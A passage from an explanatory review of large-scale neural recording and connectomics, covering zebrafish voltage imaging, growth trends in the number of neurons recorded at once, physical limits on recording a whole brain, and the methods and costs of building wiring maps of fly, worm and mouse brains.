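The main difficulty is collecting enough photons. If a camera collects N photons from a neuron in one frame, chance alone makes the count vary by a fraction of about 1/√N. With 10,000 photons, this *shot noise* is 1 per cent. Calcium signals often exceed 50 per cent of baseline brightness and last long enough for a slow camera to gather plenty of light. A voltage indicator may change by only about 10 per cent during a spike, and the camera has a few milliseconds at most to detect it. *Three-dimensional voltage imaging in live larval zebrafish brains* describes the resulting trade-off, in which the number of photons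 is fixed and imaging faster leaves fewer for resolution or signal quality. Brighter illumination yields more photons but bleaches the indicator sooner.

Zebrafish neurons make this harder because they are small. Böhm and colleagues estimate that each gives off a quarter to half as much light as a large neuron in mouse cortex. The cells also touch, so signals from neighbouring membranes mix. Early attempts to label every neuron showed only the average voltage of a region. Researchers detected single spikes by labelling only a few cells, and in 2019 a team recorded about a dozen midbrain neurons while fish swam in virtual reality. Some neurons fell silent during swimming, some fired for 20 to 30 milliseconds as it began, and others fired in step with it after a slight delay. A calcium recording would have blurred many of these differences.

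Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish*, raised the number of neurons imaged to thousands. Their light-sheet microscope had to scan the brain 200 times a second, too fast for a heavy lens to move up and down, so they kept the lens still and moved a mirror weighing about a hundredth of a gram. The mirror sat where a second lens formed an image of the brain. Two fast cameras, each photographing half of every layer, captured 30 layers in 4.98 milliseconds.

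The microscope collected about 21,000 photons per neuron in each frame, so shot noise was about 0.7 per cent. The team discarded cells whose signals were unreliable because of moving shadows from blood cells, which left between 12,935 and 19,039 probable neurons in each of four fish. When they shone ultraviolet light at the fish, neurons in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, fired in a sequence lasting about 200 milliseconds. Neurons near the outer side generally fired before those near the middle, and the order was similar when the team repeated the stimulus. The whole sequence would have fitted within a single scan of a microscope recording one volume a second.

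These recordings were short. Most trials lasted 35 seconds, and the longest continuous recording lasted 200 seconds. The excitation light was about 33 times as powerful as in whole-brain calcium imaging, and the indicator lost half its brightness in about 210 seconds. In tests for cell damage, the exposed fish did not differ significantly from unexposed fish. The researchers paralysed the fish with a drug because muscle contractions badly distorted the images.

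The method also missed spikes. When the team filmed one layer at 1,000 frames a second and kept only every fifth frame, 30 per cent of the spikes disappeared. Their indicator returned to normal in under a millisecond, so a spike's signal could begin and end between two frames. In simulations, a slower indicator that took about 4 milliseconds to recover preserved 99.7 per cent of the spikes, but it was not as bright.

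In mice, voltage imaging has reached hundreds of neurons. *FACED 2.0 enables large-scale voltage and calcium imaging in vivo* (2025) reports recording over 14,000 neurons in the visual cortex with a calcium indicator, but just over 200 with a voltage indicator and the same microscope design. In 2024, Bai and colleagues recorded more than 300 spiking neurons for over 20 minutes, far longer than the zebrafish recordings.

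### Has any animal passed 90 per cent?

Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as "whole brain" only if it includes more than 90 per cent of the neurons. In September 2025 they concluded that no method had recorded a whole brain at single-spike resolution in any animal, and this still appears to be true in late 2026. The best recording by Wang and colleagues covered about 19,000 neurons, or 24 per cent of the 78,000 they estimate for a seven-day-old zebrafish. Zanichelli and colleagues had credited an earlier version of that work with 25,000 to 33,000 neurons. MIT's *high speed microscopy reveals electrical activity across brain* quotes Wang as saying that the aim is to avoid missing any important neurons.

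Zanichelli and colleagues also make the broader claim that nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons individually at any speed. This is less certain for the zebrafish, because estimates of its neuron count differ. Their figure of about 80 per cent for the 2013 recording assumes 100,000 neurons. With Janelia's estimate of 140,000, it would be 57 per cent. A third estimate, 78,000, is lower than the 80,000 neurons reported in the recording, so either that estimate is too low or the software counted some things that were not separate neurons. ZAPBench's 70,000 neurons would be 90 per cent of 78,000. Even so, a recording at one volume a second is too slow to resolve spikes.

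The worm needs a different test, since few of its neurons spike. Recording 272 of its 302 neurons would pass the 90 per cent mark, but a complete record would also have to track small, smooth voltage changes. Researchers have so far used voltage indicators on individual worm neurons for 30 to 60 seconds at a time.

### Chemical signals that the films leave out

Even a perfect recording of every neuron's voltage would not show which chemicals the cells release. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, can change how groups of neurons respond to their inputs. Neuropeptides can act over seconds to hours. Two brains with the same pattern of spikes at one moment could therefore respond differently to the next stimulus.

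Researchers can make some of these chemicals visible with sensors that brighten when a particular molecule binds to them. Kawashima and colleagues combined such sensors with voltage imaging to study serotonin neurons in zebrafish that were learning how hard to swim. Voltage imaging showed that the neurons stopped firing as each bout of swimming began and then rebounded, more strongly if the fish saw that its effort had moved it forward. Sensors for two other neurotransmitters showed an inhibitory signal arriving with the swimming and an excitatory one following, which suggests that these signals caused the pause and the rebound. When the researchers destroyed nearby inhibitory neurons, both effects weakened.

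Each sensor detects one chemical or a few related ones, and there are far more chemicals than sensors. In zebrafish, researchers can use sensors for dopamine, noradrenaline and several other transmitters, but they have identified more than 100 neuropeptides in the fish's brain. In mice, sensors exist for a few neuropeptides, including oxytocin and somatostatin, while chemical analyses have found 500 to 850 peptides in the brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides.

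## How fast the number of recorded neurons grows, and what limits it

In the 1950s neuroscientists recorded one neuron at a time, or at most a few. Probes now record about a thousand at once, and microscopes have filmed a million. In *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (2011), Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording measured how fast the number of neurons recorded at once had grown. Other researchers have since used their trend to guess when somebody might record every neuron in a mouse or a person.

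### How long the number takes to double

Stevenson and Kording collected 56 studies from about five decades and plotted the number of neurons recorded at once against the date. According to Musacchio, the points fell roughly on a straight line when the vertical axis was logarithmic, so that each step up multiplied the count by the same factor. Such a line means exponential growth:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/T)

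Here N₀ is the count in a starting year t₀, and T is the doubling time. Taking logarithms gives log₂ N = log₂ N₀ + (t − t₀)/T, so plotting log₂ N against t gives a line with slope 1/T. Stevenson and Kording estimated T at 7.4 ± 0.4 years, or about 108-fold growth in 50 years. They compared this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

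They also forecast recordings of around 1,000 neurons within 15 years. That was a good forecast, since Chang and colleagues averaged 1,139 in 2026.

If anything, growth has been a little faster than the old line. Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013), in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, gave about 250 neurons as the reach of electrode arrays at the time. Going from 250 to 1,139 in 13 years takes 2.2 doublings of 5.9 years each. Two points make a poor trend, but Stevenson himself had shortened his estimate to 6 years by 2021. (His web page, Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, still gives about 7.)

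In *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021) kept the original trend line and added newer recordings, including imaging. Electrode counts had kept up with the line, and imaging counts had risen faster. They warned that imaging's large counts come with slower sampling, noisier signals or shallower depth.

Patrick Mineault then used their data on his blog, xcorr, to test whether the doubling time is getting shorter. He first fitted a constant doubling time to the electrode recordings and got 4.5 years. Much of the difference from Stevenson's figure may come from the statistical method. Fitting a line to the logarithms of the counts gives a recording of 10 neurons the same weight as one of 1,000. Mineault used Poisson regression, which gives more weight to large counts, most of which are recent.

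Mineault next let the doubling time shrink over the years. The resulting curve looked like a much better fit, and it put the doubling time in 2021 at 3.6 years, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.5 to 3.7. Stevenson redid the analysis with slightly different models and got 4.5 to 5.6 years. Mineault's narrow interval is therefore a poor measure of the real uncertainty, because it leaves out the choice of model, which can change the estimate by a year or more.

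Forecasts depend heavily on whether growth accelerates. Mineault's accelerating curve reaches a million neurons recorded with electrodes by 2045, which would require the count to double every 1.9 years on average from 1,139 in 2026. If the count doubled every six years instead, it would reach only about 10,000 by 2045.

For imaging, Mineault estimated that the number of recorded neurons doubles in just under two years, but cautioned that new data could change this estimate a lot. So far, growth has been slower. One million mouse neurons had been recorded by 2021, according to an early version of the review by Urai and colleagues, and Zanichelli and colleagues still gave about one million as the limit in September 2025. At Mineault's rate, the record would have doubled twice in that time, to four million.

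### What the count leaves out

The trend follows the largest recordings of each period, so it describes the frontier better than typical practice. Stevenson asks visitors to his web page to send him recordings he has missed, and people are probably more likely to notice and report a record-setting experiment than a routine one.

The chart also plots very different experiments together. *Improving scalability in systems neuroscience* (Chen and Pesaran, 2021) describes the electrode data as including both living animals and tissue in a dish. Neurons in a patch of retina lying flat on an electrode array are much easier to record than the same number deep inside a moving animal's brain. Teams can also record more neurons by inserting more probes, without improving the probes themselves.

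The count also depends on how strictly a neuron is defined. In the brain-wide map from 139 mice, only about one sorted unit in eight passed the stricter checks. A factor of eight equals three doublings, or about 22 years of progress at the original rate, so two teams with identical recordings could appear decades apart if only one applied the strict checks.

Each additional neuron recorded can add less information than the last, even when the neurons are well isolated. Stevenson and Kording tested how well the activity of other recorded neurons predicts a neuron's spikes. In data from motor and visual cortex, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so going from 10 to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. They expected the gains to level off once a recording included most of the inputs that matter.

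### Counting samples as well as neurons

Zanichelli and colleagues use a measure that takes speed into account. For N neurons sampled f times a second, they define the bandwidth of a recording as

B = N × min(f, 200 Hz)

where min means the smaller of the two values. The cap of 200 samples a second keeps the much faster electrodes from swamping the comparison with calcium imaging. For the two-probe recording by Chang and colleagues, B is 1,139 × 200, or about 228,000 samples a second. For the million-neuron imaging session, it is 1,000,000 × 2, or 2 million.

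| Recording | Neurons | Samples per second, after the cap | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, two probes | 1,139 | 200 | 228,000 |
| Mouse cortex, calcium imaging | 1,000,000 | 2 | 2,000,000 |
| Zebrafish, calcium imaging (ZAPBench) | about 70,000 | about 1 | about 70,000 |
| Zebrafish, voltage imaging (best fish) | 19,039 | 200 | 3,800,000 |

The imaging session covers 878 times as many neurons as the probes, but its bandwidth is only about nine times as large. Voltage imaging in the zebrafish has a higher bandwidth than either, though it covers less than a fiftieth as many neurons as the mouse imaging session.

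Marblestone and colleagues consider 1,000 samples a second necessary to catch the fastest trains of spikes. If the cap were 1,000 instead of 200, the probes would score 1.1 million, more than half the score of the million-neuron session.

As Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge, B also doesn't account for how long a recording lasts. At 3.8 million samples a second, the longest continuous voltage recording (200 seconds) would contain about 760 million samples. The two-hour ZAPBench recording contains about 500 million, so the advantage of voltage imaging is much smaller when measured by total samples.

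A sample is also not a fixed amount of information. If a neuron spikes with probability p in each millisecond, independently of what it did before, then its spike train carries at most

H = 1,000 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits per second

Marblestone and colleagues calculated H for a neuron that fires five times a second. Its chance of firing in any millisecond is p = 0.005, so H is about 45 bits a second, even though a record of whether it fired in each millisecond has 1,000 yes-or-no entries a second. At 500 spikes a second, H reaches 1,000 bits a second. Chen and Pesaran expect recordings of 10,000 to a million neurons to contain redundant information, because many of the neurons will vary together. B is useful for rough comparisons between different methods, but doubling B doesn't double what a researcher learns.

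Bandwidth has grown faster than electrode counts. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it has increased about a hundredfold since 2008, which means it doubled about every 2.6 years over those 17 years.

### Extrapolating to a whole brain

Zanichelli and colleagues use a round figure of 100 million neurons for the mouse brain as a target. Going from one million recorded neurons to 100 million would take about 6.6 doublings, or 40 to 49 years at 6 to 7.4 years per doubling. More careful counts put the mouse brain at 50 to 70 million neurons, which would shorten the time by three to seven years.

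That calculation starts from the number of neurons recorded with calcium imaging, which is slow. A calculation for recordings of single spikes has to start from a much lower number. Even 10,000 neurons is a generous starting point for a mouse, since probes record at most several thousand.

| From | To | Doublings | At 3.6 years each | At 6 years | At 7.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million neurons, slow imaging | Mouse brain, 100 million | 6.6 | 24 years | 40 years | 49 years |
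| 10,000 neurons, single spikes | Mouse brain, 100 million | 13.3 | 48 years | 80 years | 98 years |
| 1 million neurons, slow imaging | Human brain, 86 billion | 16.4 | 59 years | 98 years | 121 years |
| 10,000 neurons, single spikes | Human brain, 86 billion | 23.0 | 83 years | 138 years | 170 years |

Urai and colleagues gave a similarly wide range for the mouse, from two decades to a century. Yongjia, a writer on a Delft University of Technology blog, cited an estimate of 220 years for the human brain, based on the 2011 trend. Yongjia thought this a little optimistic because chip designers have to trade off power, area, noise and speed.

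The rows for slow imaging combine a neuron count from microscopes with doubling times from electrodes. With Mineault's estimate of a two-year doubling time for imaging, recording as many neurons as a mouse brain contains would take about 13 years, but the record would first have to start rising again. Zanichelli and colleagues call the step to 100 million neurons a key challenge for the coming decade. Reaching that number in ten years would require a doubling every 18 months.

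Extrapolating from bandwidth gives another estimate. Recording all 100 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times a second would give a B of 20 billion, 10,000 times that of the million-neuron recording. At 2.6 years per doubling, reaching that would take about 34 years. But much of the past growth came from switching to new methods and to small, transparent animals, neither of which makes a mouse's brain more transparent.

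All these figures hold only if nothing slows the growth. Stevenson and Kording themselves listed displaced tissue, toxicity and the bleaching of indicators among the possible obstacles.

### Heat

Marblestone and colleagues, including Kording and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, asked what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse's brain 1,000 times a second. They assumed the brain has 75 million neurons, a volume of 420 cubic millimetres and a mass of half a gram, and they presented their results as first approximations.

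Brain tissue can tolerate warming of about 2 °C for hours without severe damage. At the assumed rate of blood flow, blood removes about 38 milliwatts from each gram of tissue for every degree of warming. Half a gram warmed by 2 °C therefore loses about 38 milliwatts, rounded here to 40. Equipment that steadily releases more heat than this would warm the tissue by more than 2 °C. The true limit is probably somewhat higher, since the estimate leaves out cooling through the brain's surface, and an experiment of a minute or two could exceed it safely.

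This is a severe restriction on two-photon imaging, which needs at least one laser pulse per neuron in every frame. With 0.1 nanojoules per pulse, 100 million neurons and 1,000 frames a second, the laser would deliver

10⁸ × 1,000 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules = 10 watts

or 250 times the limit. At two frames a second, the minimum is only 20 milliwatts, so a slow film of the whole brain looks possible at first. But microscopes often need several pulses per neuron. With 12, a number Marblestone and colleagues cite from one experiment, even the slow film would need 240 milliwatts.

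Brighter indicators could help. Marblestone and colleagues calculated that quantum dots, tiny crystals that absorb pairs of infrared photons far more readily than proteins do, might bring fast imaging down to around 100 milliwatts. That is still over the limit, and researchers would also have to get the crystals into the right neurons. Another option is to have neurons make their own light, as fireflies do. The light itself would need only about 0.1 milliwatts for the whole brain, but producing it would use a substantial part of each cell's energy supply.

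Electronics inside the brain would also generate heat. Amplifiers for 7.5 million recording channels would release around 500 milliwatts, not counting the heat from processing or transmitting the data. Marblestone and colleagues concluded that implanted electronics would have to become 100 to 1,000 times more efficient.

### Displaced tissue and the reach of an electrode

The number of electrodes needed depends on how far away each one can detect a spike. The signal fades roughly exponentially, by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 28 micrometres. If a spike right next to the electrode is 100 times as strong as the background noise, it falls to the noise level at about 28 × ln 100, or 130 micrometres. Cutting the noise tenfold extends the electrode's reach only to about 190 micrometres, so better amplifiers can't replace large numbers of electrodes.

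With a reach of 130 micrometres, about 130,000 electrodes could detect every neuron in the mouse's brain. Each would pick up some 800 neurons, however, and sorting their spikes would probably be impossible. Marblestone and colleagues showed this by treating the electrode as a communication line. Its capacity is

C = W log₂(1 + S/N)

where W is the range of frequencies it carries and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. For the more distant half of those neurons, W is 10,000 hertz and S/N is about 16, which gives roughly 40,000 bits a second. Reporting the spikes of 400 neurons to the nearest millisecond takes 400,000 bits without compression. Ideal compression would reduce that to about 20,000, so the signal might just fit, but real spikes look too much alike for sorting to approach this ideal.

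Marblestone and colleagues considered 100 neurons per electrode a rough upper limit, at which recording 75 million neurons would take 750,000 electrodes. They thought current software might achieve ten neurons per electrode, which would mean 7.5 million electrodes. Real yields are far lower. Chang and colleagues got 0.37 neurons per channel, which would mean about 200 million channels.

Each electrode also takes up room. Marblestone and colleagues assumed that equipment could displace at most 1 per cent of the brain's volume, or 4.2 cubic millimetres, but they called this a guess. If each of 7.5 million electrodes had its own wire, 4 millimetres long on average, the wires could be up to about 0.4 micrometres thick. Chip factories can make wires that thin, so volume alone probably doesn't rule out this design. Inserting the wires is harder, because very thin ones buckle when pushed and any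 wire may damage blood vessels. Suggestions include pulling wires into place or threading them through the capillaries, where they might cause a stroke.

Existing probes would use up the same 1 per cent allowance much sooner. Urai and colleagues give the cross-section of a Neuropixels shank as 70 by 20 micrometres, so a 4-millimetre length displaces 0.0056 cubic millimetres, and about 750 shanks would fill the allowance. If each recorded about 142 neurons, as the shanks used by Chang and colleagues did, together they would record roughly 107,000, or 0.14 per cent of the brain's neurons. Adding more of today's probes therefore could not capture the whole mouse brain within this limit, and the hardware outside the skull would also need space.

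### Scattered light

Visible and near-infrared light typically travels only 25 to 200 micrometres through brain tissue before it scatters. If that distance is 100 micrometres, only e⁻¹⁰ of the light, or about one photon in 22,000, crosses a millimetre without scattering, and a mouse's brain is several millimetres deep. Scattered light may still get out, but a camera can't easily tell where it came from.

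Two-photon microscopes avoid much of this problem, and with infrared light they have imaged deeper than 1 millimetre. Marblestone and colleagues listed other ways around it. Chemists could develop indicators that both absorb and emit infrared light. Engineers could measure how the tissue scatters light and shape the beam to compensate, although the correction would have to keep up with changes in the scattering pattern. Ultrasound could label light according to where it originated. Optical fibres could bring the light source and detector close to the neurons, but they would again displace tissue.

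Scanning speed is another limit. A scanner that needs 0.1 microseconds to move from one neuron to the next takes 10 seconds to visit 100 million of them, 10,000 times too slow for a frame every millisecond. Faster scanning alone can't close this gap, because an indicator molecule takes 0.1 to 1 nanosecond to emit its light. Waiting that long at each neuron would limit a single beam to 10 to 100 frames a second, so a microscope would need at least 10 to 100 beams working in parallel. Engineers can probably solve this, and light beads microscopy already captures many depths in one sweep, but extra beams would add heat.

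### Getting the data out

Recording one bit per neuron per millisecond from a mouse's whole brain would produce 75 billion bits a second, which Marblestone and colleagues rounded up to 100 billion. At the rounded rate, the recording would fill 45 terabytes of storage an hour. Recording full voltage curves, with 10 bits per reading and 10,000 readings a second, would produce 100 times as much data from the same neurons.

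Optical fibres can carry data at these rates, so transmission is mainly a problem for proposals to scatter tiny wireless sensors through the brain. Radio is a poor choice for these sensors because two transmitters need to be about one wavelength apart to work independently, and at 10 gigahertz the wavelength is 3 centimetres, longer than the brain. The sensors would effectively share one channel, and sending all the data through it would take either too much power or frequencies that tissue absorbs. Ultrasound at 10 megahertz has a wavelength of only 0.15 millimetres, so many transmitters could work side by side. Marblestone and colleagues considered ultrasound and infrared light the most promising options.

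### What newer proposals claim

Kleinfeld, Luan and colleagues (2019) are more optimistic about electrodes. In *Can One Concurrently Record Electrical Spikes from Every Neuron*, they concluded that it should be possible to use existing materials, though not the ones probe makers normally use, to build rigid electrodes that record essentially every neuron in the cortex at once. They based this on estimates of the stiffness and conductivity the probes would need, the strength of the signals, the space between cells and the heat from the electronics.

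The argument is that such a device could exist, but nobody has built one. It also covers only the cortex, the brain's outer layer. A mouse's neocortex holds about 8.6 million of the brain's perhaps 70 million neurons, so recording the whole neocortex would still miss nearly nine-tenths of them.

*Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons*, a 2025 review, sets a smaller milestone of recording all of the roughly 92,000 neurons in one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. This would take 920 electrodes at the theoretical limit of 100 neurons per electrode, but nearly 250,000 channels in the same volume at the yield Chang and colleagues reported.

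Microscopes may get there sooner if slow recordings are good enough. *Multiregion neuronal activity* raises the possibility of pointing several copies of a million-neuron microscope at adjacent parts of the cortex. In theory, eight or nine copies could cover most of a mouse's neocortex at about two frames a second. The optics exist, but each copy would need its own laser, and Marblestone and colleagues noted that a typical two-photon experiment already delivers about 50 milliwatts, which is close to the heat limit for the whole brain.

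Chen and Pesaran point out that if researchers record many more neurons without running more trials, they have too few examples to work out how the neurons' activity relates to behaviour. Running more trials takes time, and the brain changes in the meantime.

Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They are more hopeful about wiring maps, because these don't require a living brain, so researchers can slice a preserved one and image it for as long as they need.

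## How wiring maps are made, and which brains have one

Most of the limits on live recording don't apply to a preserved brain. Researchers can cut it into slices so thin that scattering is no longer a problem, and image them with beams that would kill a living cell. If one microscope is too slow, they can divide the slices among several.

A wiring map shows the connections in one animal at one moment. To learn what the mapped neurons did, researchers have to record their activity before the animal dies.

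### Fixing, slicing and imaging

Researchers first fix the brain, usually by pumping chemicals through its blood vessels to lock its proteins in place. They then stain it with heavy metals, which make cell membranes look dark under an electron microscope. Fixation preserves the wiring well, but according to *BRAINCELL modelling platform for stochastic nanoscale organisation*, it distorts the finest cell structures and the space between cells.

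The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), far too thin for an ordinary light microscope to resolve. An electron microscope can resolve them, but it images only a surface or a very thin slice, so a team has to build a three-dimensional image layer by layer.

One way to make a wiring map is to cut the brain into loose sections and image each one. Researchers cut the brain of a female fly into 7,050 sections, each 40 nanometres thick, and *On human nanoscale synaptome* puts the resulting dataset at 106 terabytes. The dataset consists of 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Loose sections can tear, fold or go missing, and each lost section leaves a gap in every axon that passed through it.

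The team that mapped a male fly scanned the surface of the tissue instead of loose sections. They cut the nervous system into 66 pieces, scanned each one, shaved off an extremely thin layer and scanned again, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. They ran seven microscopes for 13 months. The images divide the tissue into 160 trillion cubes, or voxels, 8 nanometres on a side. This gives the same detail in all directions, but the shaving destroys the tissue, so nobody can rescan it for a better image.

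Software then aligns the images. Sections stretch and warp, and an error of 50 nanometres is enough to shift a thin axon onto its neighbour. Alignment tends to be worst at the edges of the tissue, so *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex* started tracing cells about 10 micrometres below the brain's surface.

### Tracing neurons, and what one wrong merge does

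The next step, segmentation, assigns each voxel to a cell. For the male fly, the team used Google's flood-filling networks. These start at a point inside a neuron and repeatedly predict which neighbouring voxels belong to it, so the traced shape grows along the branches until the network finds no more voxels to add.

The software makes two kinds of mistake. A *split* breaks one neuron into pieces, and a *merge* joins parts of different neurons. Suppose two neurons each have 100 inputs and 100 outputs. A signal can take 100 × 100 = 10,000 routes through each, or 20,000 in all. If the software merges the two neurons, the map shows 200 × 200 = 40,000 routes, and half are false. A split that cuts off half of one neuron's outputs removes 5,000 routes from the map but adds no false ones.

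Merges also chain together, so if the software joins neuron A to B and B to C, all three become one object. Once the average neuron takes part in more than one random merge, a giant object begins to spread through the map. Developers therefore tend to tune their programs to leave too many splits, which people can repair later.

Long neurons suffer most. If mistakes occur at random, one for every d millimetres of wire on average, the chance that a neuron with L millimetres of wire has none is

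P = e^(−L/d)

If software makes one mistake per 10 millimetres of wire on average, it has a 90 per cent chance of tracing a neuron with 1 millimetre of wire without a mistake, but less than a 1 per cent chance for a neuron with 50 millimetres. The branches of a mouse neuron can add up to many centimetres, so software that does well on a fly brain can still make mistakes in nearly every neuron of a mouse brain.

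A separate program detects synapses. In the male fly it found 46 million sites that release neurotransmitter and 312 million that receive it, since one release site in a fly usually faces several receivers. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* reports a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.81, meaning that 18 per cent of the synapses the program detected were not real and that it missed 19 per cent of the real ones.

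These errors matter less for strong connections. If two neurons share five synapses and the program misses each one independently, the chance of missing all five is 0.19⁵, or about 1 in 4,000. The program misses a connection with one synapse 19 per cent of the time, and many of the false detections probably appear as single-synapse connections too. Researchers therefore often leave the weakest connections out of their analyses.

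### Proofreading, and how complete a finished map is

People then correct the segmentation, a step called *proofreading*. They examine each traced cell in three dimensions for branches that stop abruptly or shapes no neuron would have, check the original images, and join or separate the pieces.

Proofreading the male fly's wiring map took about 44 person-years, or about half an hour per neuron at 2,000 working hours a year. The team proofread every fragment with more than 100 synaptic connections. They then checked their coverage using cell nuclei, and 98.9 per cent of the 141,780 nuclei that seemed to belong to neurons were inside a proofread neuron.

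The map is nearly complete for neurons but not for synapses. About 94 per cent of the release sites belong to a proofread neuron, but only 42 per cent of the receiving sites do. Many of the remaining receiving sites lie on thin twigs that nobody has managed to attach to a larger branch. Only 40.1 per cent of connections have both ends on proofread neurons, which a connection needs to be useful.

UKRI, the British public research funder, announced that scientists had mapped "every connection" in the fly's brain and nerve cord, putting the total at 124 million. That is about 40 per cent of the 312 million receiving sites, so the total appears to leave out the other 60 per cent. Earlier fly maps are no more complete. If the missing synapses are spread evenly, most connections will look weaker than they are but still appear on the map. Two neurons that share ten synapses would show about four,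 and would seem unconnected only 0.6 per cent of the time. But the loss may well be uneven, because some cells have more thin twigs than others.

### From a worm to a piece of human cortex

| Tissue | Neurons | State of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | 302 | First finished in 1986, with about ten complete maps since |
| Female fly, brain | about 140,000 | Finished in 2024 |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | about 166,700 | Finished; in *Cell* in September 2026 |
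| Larval zebrafish, brain | about 100,000 to 140,000 | Several scans; proofreading under way in September 2025 |
| Human, 1 cubic millimetre of cortex | about 16,000 | 104 neurons fully proofread |

White and colleagues completed the first connectome, that of a worm, in 1986. Computers at the time could not process the images well enough, so the researchers traced the neurons by hand, which took more than ten years according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*. Their map was a composite of several worms. The newer maps each come from a single worm, and together they cover both sexes and five stages of development.

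The map of the female fly brain is called FlyWire, after the consortium that produced it. It stops at the neck, so to follow a signal from the brain into the nerve cord, researchers had to match its neurons with those in a map of another animal. The male map includes an intact neck, so they can trace a path from the eye to the leg in one individual.

Having wiring maps of both sexes also lets researchers compare them. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that just under 5 per cent of neurons in the male brain are absent from the female or differ in form. Because these cells make many connections, 12 per cent of the male's neurons are wired differently. The comparison relies on one male brain, one complete female brain and part of a second, so some of the differences could be between individuals rather than sexes.

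The maps agree well about a fly's cell types. The team matched 97.5 per cent of the male's neurons to a cell type in an earlier map, and had to revise the types of only about 4 per cent of FlyWire's neurons. In an earlier comparison of FlyWire with a map of half a fly brain, researchers had to revise more than 44 per cent of the cell types.

**The zebrafish.** A finished map of the larval zebrafish brain would be the first of a whole vertebrate brain. One team published a scan of a whole larval brain in 2022, and others have followed. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that segmentation was complete for several brains and that they expected a full connectome soon. A year later, Januszewski and Jain still described research on fish as ongoing. As of late 2026, no fully proofread map of the whole brain appears to have been published.

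In 2024 Shapson-Coe and colleagues described a fragment of a woman's temporal cortex, about a cubic millimetre in volume, whose images they had released three years earlier. Only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons, or 0.65 per cent, were fully proofread. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that proofreading took more than 3.5 hours per neuron, about seven times the average for the male fly. At that rate, one person would need around 28 years to proofread the rest of the fragment, and a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours.

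Published figures for the fragment's share of the brain disagree, even within the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. They give 0.00007 per cent in the text and 0.000001 per cent in a table. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the share is

1 / 1,200,000 ≈ 0.00000083, or 0.00008 per cent

The first figure is about right and fits a slightly larger brain. The second is about 80 times too small, probably because somebody rounded the fraction to 0.000001 and added a percent sign without multiplying by 100. The share is smaller by neuron count than by volume, at 16,000 out of 86 billion, or 0.00002 per cent, because the cerebellum packs its neurons much more tightly than the cortex. The 104 proofread neurons are about one in 830 million of the brain's neurons.

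### What a whole mouse brain would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm's connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, or about $5 million in total, and that recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. These figures are best estimates rather than audited accounts, and they cover every step from preparing the tissue to proofreading.

At $100 per neuron, the mouse's roughly 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion. The true cost is probably higher, because mouse neurons are much larger than those of a fish larva, which gives the software more chances to make errors.

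The most detailed costing for mapping a whole mouse brain is *Scaling up connectomics*, a plan published in 2023 by the research charity Wellcome. Its summary recommends aiming for a complete map within 10 to 15 years and estimates that manual proofreading might take around 100,000 person-years with 2023 technology. Payne's *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (2024) and Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* give Wellcome's figures for each stage.

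| Stage | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging, with 20 electron microscopes | About 5 years | $200–300 million |
| Alignment and segmentation | 2 years | About $800 million |
| Proofreading | 7–15 years | $7–21 billion |

Payne attributes more than 95 per cent of the cost to proofreading, while the figures in the table give 86 to 95 per cent. Machines do most of the imaging and segmentation, but a person still has to look at each neuron to proofread it. For 70 million neurons, 100,000 person-years allows nearly three hours each, close to what the experts needed for the human fragment. Finishing in ten years would take 10,000 full-time proofreaders.

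The imaging estimate already assumes faster microscopes. Twenty machines running for five years would have to cover about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 per machine each year. Five microscopes took almost six months to image the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex that researchers have already mapped, a rate of about 0.4 cubic millimetres per machine each year. Newer microscopes that scan with many beams at once can close some of this gap.

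Storage estimates range from 500 petabytes to an exabyte, which is 1,000 petabytes. The lower figure assumes voxels 10 nanometres on a side, stored at one byte each. A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ of these voxels, so 500 cubic millimetres take up 500 petabytes. The higher figure is scaled up from the mapped cubic millimetre, which filled more than 2 petabytes because its images were sharper within each section. Payne, citing Wellcome, puts the price of storing the raw images in the cloud at more than $1 billion. Compression could greatly reduce this, as Zanichelli and colleagues cite methods that shrink such data up to 128-fold.

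### Cheaper proofreading

The most direct way to reduce proofreading is to make fewer segmentation errors. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest segmentation methods have cut important error rates at least tenfold. They think proofreading a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain now costs about as much as imaging it.

If proofreading a whole mouse brain became ten times cheaper too, it would still cost $0.7 to 2.1 billion. But the saving may be smaller than the drop in errors, because proofreaders have to find mistakes as well as fix them, and rare mistakes can take just as long to find.

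*Expansion microscopy* replaces the electron microscope altogether. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel, loosen the bonds that hold it together and add water, and everything swells evenly in all directions. A light microscope that can separate points about 300 nanometres apart can then separate points that were originally much closer:

effective resolution = 300 nanometres / expansion factor

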